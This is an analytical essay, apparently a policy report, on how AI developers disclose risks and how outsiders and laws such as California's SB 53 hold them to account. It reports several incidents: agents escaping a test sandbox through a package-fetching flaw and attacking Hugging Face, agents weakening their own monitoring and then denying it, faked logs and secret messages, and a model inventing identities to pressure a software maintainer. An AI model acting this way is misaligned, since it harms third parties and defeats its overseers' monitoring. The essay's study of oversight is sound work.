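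Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also asks for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary published two days later, lists among the proposed principles outside evaluators with employee-like access and a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. GovAI had argued after version 3.0 that if Anthropic really believed competition was the obstacle, it should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's essay partly meets that criticism, but Anthropic's lobbying on the bills that follow will be a better test of its support for such rules than the delay is.

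## What published test results and risk reports have revealed

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it began publishing regular risk reports. A report can replace a promise only if outsiders can judge it. By late 2026, outsiders had far more information than in 2023, including a good deal about particular accidents and test scores. But even reviewers with access to unpublished material could not estimate the overall risk with much confidence.

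### What each document lets an outsider check

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's test results and safeguards, usually at release | Whether the developer ran the tests it promised; scores on public benchmarks | Private tests; models that only staff use |
| Risk report | An argument about the overall risk from a company's models over several months | Whether the conclusion follows from the claims | Much of the evidence behind the claims |
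| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for one use | Whether each claim has support | Everything, if the company keeps it internal |
| Incident disclosure | What a model did, how the company found out and what it changed | Anything that victims or website logs also recorded | Incidents that nobody found or reported |
| Government test result | A public body's measurements of a model | The method, and how models from different companies compare | The test items; often the terms of access |

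Companies publish a system card when they release a model, which is too late to warn anyone about dangers the model posed while staff were already using it. Risk reports can cover that period. METR (2026) has argued for periodically assessing a whole company rather than single models, and it piloted such an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

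Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power, where operators write them for a regulator. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026 as part of its new internal reviews. An internal safety case may well make a company more careful, but graders outside the company cannot read it.

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published safety case. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security sections of that month's report, notes that two of the report's four risk ratings got worse, though none rose above "low". The rating for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, went from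 "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that catch dangerous requests, a gap no outsider could have found from a system card.

### Disclosure since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which the company discloses enough. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it.

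The method behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index has changed with each edition. In 2023 the researchers scored companies on what was already public and let them contest the results. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote many of the indicators, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI.

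| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In 2025, the average score of the five companies in the table, which the researchers scored every time, fell back to where it started. The addition of secretive companies therefore can't be the only reason the overall average fell. Two of those companies, xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney, both scored 14, and Stanford HAI writes that they share nothing about their models' data, risks or safeguards. The new indicators may explain part of the five companies' decline, but not all of it, because Wan and colleagues found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose.

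The index is a poor guide to openness about severe risks. A third of its indicators concern data, labour and computing power, and IBM got the top score of 95 despite having no framework for severe risks. Its findings on testing are more useful. Companies report many tests of their models but say little about how they ran them, and none adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Readers therefore can't rule out that a model did well on a test because it was trained on the answers.

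Some companies have also published system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling that version experimental, and published its first model card three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. All three developers had made public promises about reporting on their models, but they had room to decide which releases those promises covered.

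### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment in eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The next three are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that misalignment appearing only in some situations should also do little harm. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe in most of these cases, but are only "somewhat likely" to do so in the worst one, where the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model is low.

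The third claim rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic says two of them make pervasive misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons, but the case is much weaker if one problem, such as a model that hides its aims well, would undermine several of them at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced deeper access for METR staff on 15 October, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of the review's conclusions in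 response to Anthropic's feedback.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and its models posed a low risk as of July 2026. It based that view mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

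METR could agree with the report's conclusion and still think the report had done little to establish it, because a reassuring report is weak evidence if it would probably have been reassuring even when the risk was high. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high, and that a report like this would be reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Reading a reassuring report should then lower the reader's 10% only to about 8%. If the methods were good enough to cut that 70% to 10%, the same report should lower it to about 1%.

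Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made Anthropic look safer than it was, and people who read only the public version had no way of knowing this. Companies can have good reasons to redact such examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them.

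The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also gets weaker with each new model. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and misjudged which results mattered.

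METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's previous risk report said about AI models automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

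In its November review of the same topic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but this time thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This gives some support to the worry that Anthropic has reasons to judge its own models below a threshold, though it falls well short of showing that the company's judgment was wrong in this case.

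### Incidents

Between January and July 2026, agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI broke into or interfered with real systems. The public learned of these events in very different ways.

| What happened | When | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system | January | Anthropic disclosed it in September |
| OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers and Reuters revealed it in September |
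| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted real people during a UK government test | Noticed on 28 July | The UK AI Security Institute disclosed it on 4 August |

A public body made the fastest disclosure of a problem when it reported on its own badly contained test. Anthropic took the longest because it had missed the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three break-ins and announced them on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had left out. It then scanned 481 million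 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The wider search is somewhat reassuring, though it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the conduct of others. The discovery of the fourth case is more instructive. Anthropic had made an honest effort to find every case, but it learned that it had missed one only when it faced the prospect of an outside reader.

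OpenAI had known for weeks about the wiki, where its agents had made more than 15,000 edits. After Reuters reported the story, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. CTech reports that OpenAI also cited the lack of a clear industry standard for reporting such behaviour. There is no such standard, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owners what its agents have done. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more websites. Some of the evidence came from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which had logged tens of thousands of visits to a single news article.

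OpenAI then began to publish cases more systematically. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

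A count of published incidents depends on how hard a company looked and how much it chose to disclose, as well as on what its models did. OpenAI's 19 incidents therefore don't measure how often its agents misbehave, and they can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's four, because the two companies searched different records and used different definitions. A fair comparison would need a rate, such as serious incidents per million hours of agent work, and a shared definition of "serious".

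### What the British government has published

The UK AI Security Institute's incident report comes closer to giving a rate, because every model faced the same task. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

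According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those ten runs. That was 21% of its 43 runs, against about 1% for the other models together. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed, and Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet and switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and it accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The 21% is therefore useful for comparing Mythos 5 with other models on one unusual challenge, but not for estimating how often the released version does anything similar.

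The institute also publishes results on what models can do. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models had no safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Results like these are probably the most trustworthy evidence available about models' abilities, because the institute sells nothing and tests several companies' models. They don't show how much harm would follow, which also depends on who gets access to the models and how well real networks are defended.

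### Whether openness costs a company

Companies that disclose more tend to get higher safety grades, although companies sometimes fear that disclosure only gives critics more to work with. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, and the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This is unsurprising because the institute gives credit for disclosure. DeepSeek is the main exception, with a middling transparency score and one of the lowest safety grades.

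Journalists and other commentators are less forgiving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that many experts were questioning the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had just disclosed break-ins. A company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose, so the article would not have mentioned it. Anthropic's risk assessment has also received more detailed criticism than any other company's, because it is the longest one published and Anthropic lets METR review it.

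Some critics give developers credit for disclosing problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz goes through a list of alarming admissions, such as a period when unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and credits Anthropic for disclosing things it did not have to. Concealing a problem can also damage a company's reputation. OpenAI probably got worse coverage for staying quiet about the wiki than it would have for announcing it. But that secret came out, and a company deciding what to disclose will also consider the chance that a problem stays hidden.

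Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle of the table, which fits these mixed incentives. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, grading will probably push the most secretive companies towards the average but is unlikely to push any company much beyond it.

### Why more data has not settled the level of risk

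Anthropic's quick tests for biological weapons risk mostly check whether a model knows relevant biology. While models failed them, the results were good evidence that the risk was low, since a model that lacks the knowledge can hardly pass it on. Once models passed most of them, the results could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, because a novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon.

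Better tests have reduced uncertainty about the risks, but much remains. In a trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points, while those who also had the model scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The model improved scores about 2.5 times, but at the extremes of both margins, the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. An improvement of 1.3 times would be modest, while 6.3 times would be alarming. The trial scored only written plans, so it didn't test whether people could carry them out.

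Anthropic then supported a large trial in a real laboratory. It says the results were still ambiguous, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. More money could pay for bigger trials, but it can't make them fast enough to keep up with releases. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway, which seems sensible when the possible harm is so large. But neither the safeguards nor the ambiguous trial shows whether the danger is real.

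Tests for misalignment are hard to interpret because the model may know it is being tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a repeat of the hacking challenge. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models recognising the evaluation. Repeating the same test would not settle the question, because both explanations predict good behaviour. Settling it would require other evidence, such as how the models behave in real use or a reliable way to read what a model recognises about its situation.

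Even full access may not be enough for reviewers to reach firm conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They write that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to put it together. The public knows even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, but it also grows stronger as the evidence becomes more important.

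### Who chooses the reviewer

A company that wants an outside review of its risk report chooses the reviewer, decides what the reviewer may see and usually has some say over what the reviewer may publish. These terms have varied in METR's work with Anthropic. For its first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report, a draft of criticisms by Anthropic's own staff, and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) again received non-public evidence. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. In the four-company pilot, the companies could decide which private evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

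The terms improved in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace, and that it cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still redact private information, but METR may disclose that it has done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders know from such disclosures that the November redactions were so extensive.

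METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which makes money less of a concern. The writer SE Gyges thinks other ties matter more, and concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not audit that client, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

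The last objection is the strongest. The one about social ties fits less well with METR's record, since a reviewer compromised by those ties would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. But METR wrote that when the overall risk was still judged "low". Nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer concludes that the risk is high and the company wants to release the model anyway, which is when a company that can end the arrangement has the most reason to do so.

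### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

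They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and picked 233 of them at random for the new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

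Audit reports under the old system were largely unreliable. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, with many readings just below it. The engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% were over. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories in the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those still under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

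The trial shows that the same profession can report far more honestly when its clients no longer control its income. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which change mattered most. It is therefore hard to say how much METR's unpaid status helps while Anthropic still chooses the reviewer and nobody repeats the reviewer's work.

Other differences weaken the comparison further. Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model, so assigning them at random would achieve little for now. Gujarat's regulator could also compare readings with a legal limit and punish factories that exceeded it. And no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe the way a probe measures the dust leaving a chimney, so a second reviewer who disagreed with METR about that chance would not have shown that METR was wrong.

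Much of what goes into a risk report can be checked directly, including whether a test environment was connected to the internet, what share of planted misbehaviour a monitor catches, how often an attack gets past a filter, and whether a search of transcripts missed anything. Anthropic's fourth break-in was found through something like an accidental repeat measurement. A public body or an industry fund could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of such checks at every company, without first agreeing with anyone about how dangerous the models are.

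## What changes when a safety promise becomes a legal duty

In Gujarat, honest audits mattered because a regulator could punish a factory that exceeded the pollution limit. An AI company that broke its own safety policy used to risk little more than bad publicity. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

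### What California requires

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the most duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

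The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Large developers must also:

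- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use
- give certain employees an anonymous way to raise the alarm, and not retaliate against them
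- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework.

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

The public sees only part of what the state receives. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), although the emergency office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Late amendments to the bill narrowed which whistleblowers qualify for protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to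 rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and China

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat offences. The European Union combines binding duties in its AI Act with a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
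|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

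Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, also follows California in requiring developers to publish their own frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites it, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as a sign that American states are converging on this model.

The European Code is more demanding than the state laws. Besides defining levels of risk, signatories have to decide in advance which levels are unacceptable. They also have to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to find another way to show the regulator that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

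Most of the experience so far comes from California, because New York has had nothing to enforce yet and Europe could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

China regulates the product instead of the company's promises. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The pass marks in a technical standard from February 2024 include acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 sampled test questions and refusals on no more than 5% of a set of questions the model should answer. These requirements are easier to check than almost anything in a Western safety framework. But the standard is mainly about content, especially political content, and the 2023 rules do not cover models not offered to the public, so a Chinese company could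 comply fully and still do badly on a test of how it manages catastrophic risks.

### The fine and the gain from breaking the rule

A fine deters a profit-seeking company only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the framework rules to apply, takes in $1 million every 17.5 hours, while one with $20 billion takes in that amount every 26 minutes.

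Suppose the larger company's framework requires another month of testing, and the new model will raise its revenue by 1%. Releasing the model a month early would bring in about $17 million. If the company expects a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine for one violation, its expected penalty is $0.5 million. The fine would have to be about $33 million to offset the gain.

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each day of non-compliance were a separate violation, the maximum for a month would be $30 million and the expected penalty $15 million, close to the gain. Under the European limit of 3% of revenue, the maximum would be $600 million and the expected penalty $300 million.

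A lawsuit under SB 53 can make a company's internal documents public as well as lead to a fine, and it may worry business customers and investors. A company might therefore take the law more seriously than the size of the fine suggests, particularly if it has built its reputation on safety.

### Why a company might promise less

The penalty also gives companies a reason to write easier rules for themselves. If one company promises five safeguards and keeps four, while another promises two and keeps both, the first is probably safer, but it is the only one that has broken the law.

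SB 53 partly limits this by listing topics that every framework must address, but a company can address a topic in words that are almost impossible to violate. In August 2025, a month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. The bill was already before the legislature, so xAI's lawyers may have been preparing for it, or they may just have disliked the promise.

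A developer can also keep two documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets the company set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without committing an offence each time it misses one. But the promises that get the most public attention may then have the least legal force. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by changing the voluntary policy.

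Even with the two documents separate, Anthropic could not lawfully use either to claim protections it doesn't have, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. A grader who wants to know how firm a promise is should still check which document contains it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

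The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework. The group read the framework as requiring a model with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, so the safeguards did not apply. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed out that it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

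The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts.

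OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it on the day of the release, and then decided whether the model met the condition. If a company can defend itself by explaining what it meant by an unclear rule, an ambiguous framework protects it better than a clear one. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write clearly, though not to promise more.

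The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, but it concerned a different event.

### A break-in that OpenAI did not have to report

That event was the July attack on Hugging Face, which began as a test. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and put them in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they got out. The environment had one connection to the outside, a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained more privileges, and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access.

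OpenAI's models then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said it had traced the attack to its own models.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The reason lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

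- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception, but the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply. The lawyer would also have to show that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the state was evidently not persuaded that it did.

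Europe's Code might have produced a different answer, because it puts serious cybersecurity breaches in their own category, with a five-day deadline, and a report can be due even if no one is hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the attack even though SB 53 did not require it to. This is only weak evidence that disclosure rules are unnecessary, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' earlier takeover of a German-language wiki, which SB 53 also did not require it to report.

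The lack of a legal duty also limited what outsiders could learn afterwards. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the groups also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin told the site that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

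State lawyers can question OpenAI without its agreement. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Bonta served it with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The gap in SB 53's reporting rule therefore did not protect OpenAI from the state. But prosecutors could act only because the victim had noticed the attack and OpenAI had admitted to it.

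### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. She and Fortune report that OpenAI had earlier fought the bill, though the Future of Life Institute records no public position by OpenAI.

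The proposal is fairly narrow. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The attack on Hugging Face fits that definition, but the takeover of the wiki might not, because changing public pages doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

OpenAI's motives for requesting regulation are hard to judge. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies like OpenAI could absorb such costs but that competitors might not. So the rule could help OpenAI whether or not it cares about safety, and the request is good evidence only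 that OpenAI thinks it can afford the rule. The rule would still be a good one even if OpenAI's motives were selfish.

In September, OpenAI went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed four California bills, two of them on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

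California passed two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that they create a framework for state-recognised auditors and verification organisations, which only Connecticut and Virginia had done before. This could help with the shortage of qualified reviewers. However, recognising auditors is a smaller step than requiring frontier developers to hire them, and SB 53 does not require audits.

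### Whether law improves conduct

The best evidence in favour of legal duties is timing. Several companies updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and Meta described its new whistleblowing procedures in the same words as SB 53. The law seems very likely to have caused some of these changes, at least those to documents.

Mistral seems to be evidence against the idea that law improves conduct. It is based in Paris, under the strictest of these laws, yet it came last in the July 2026 Index, with no published safety framework.

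But we can learn little from this comparison, because the AI Act applies to every company that sells its models in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Google face the same European duties as Mistral, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before the EU could impose fines. And under the Code, developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, not the public, so a company could do a lot for the regulator without earning credit from a grader who relies on published documents.

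The favourable evidence has similar faults. Lawmakers based SB 53 on what leading companies were already doing, so a company that complies may not have changed anything. Companies also revise their policies before a law takes effect, for reasons that include grades, rivals and new models, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate those reasons. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

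Some narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether the law makes companies publish reports on time. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. Someone could count how often companies published late, or not at all, before and after the law took effect, and compare this with something the law does not require, such as running a bug bounty. If punctuality improved but bug bounties did not become more common, the law would be the most likely reason for the improvement. This comparison would not measure whether the law prevents accidents, which is harder to study because companies need not report all accidents to California, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

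### The argument for "trust but verify"

The most developed defence of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published on 10 November. It starts from a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait for better evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

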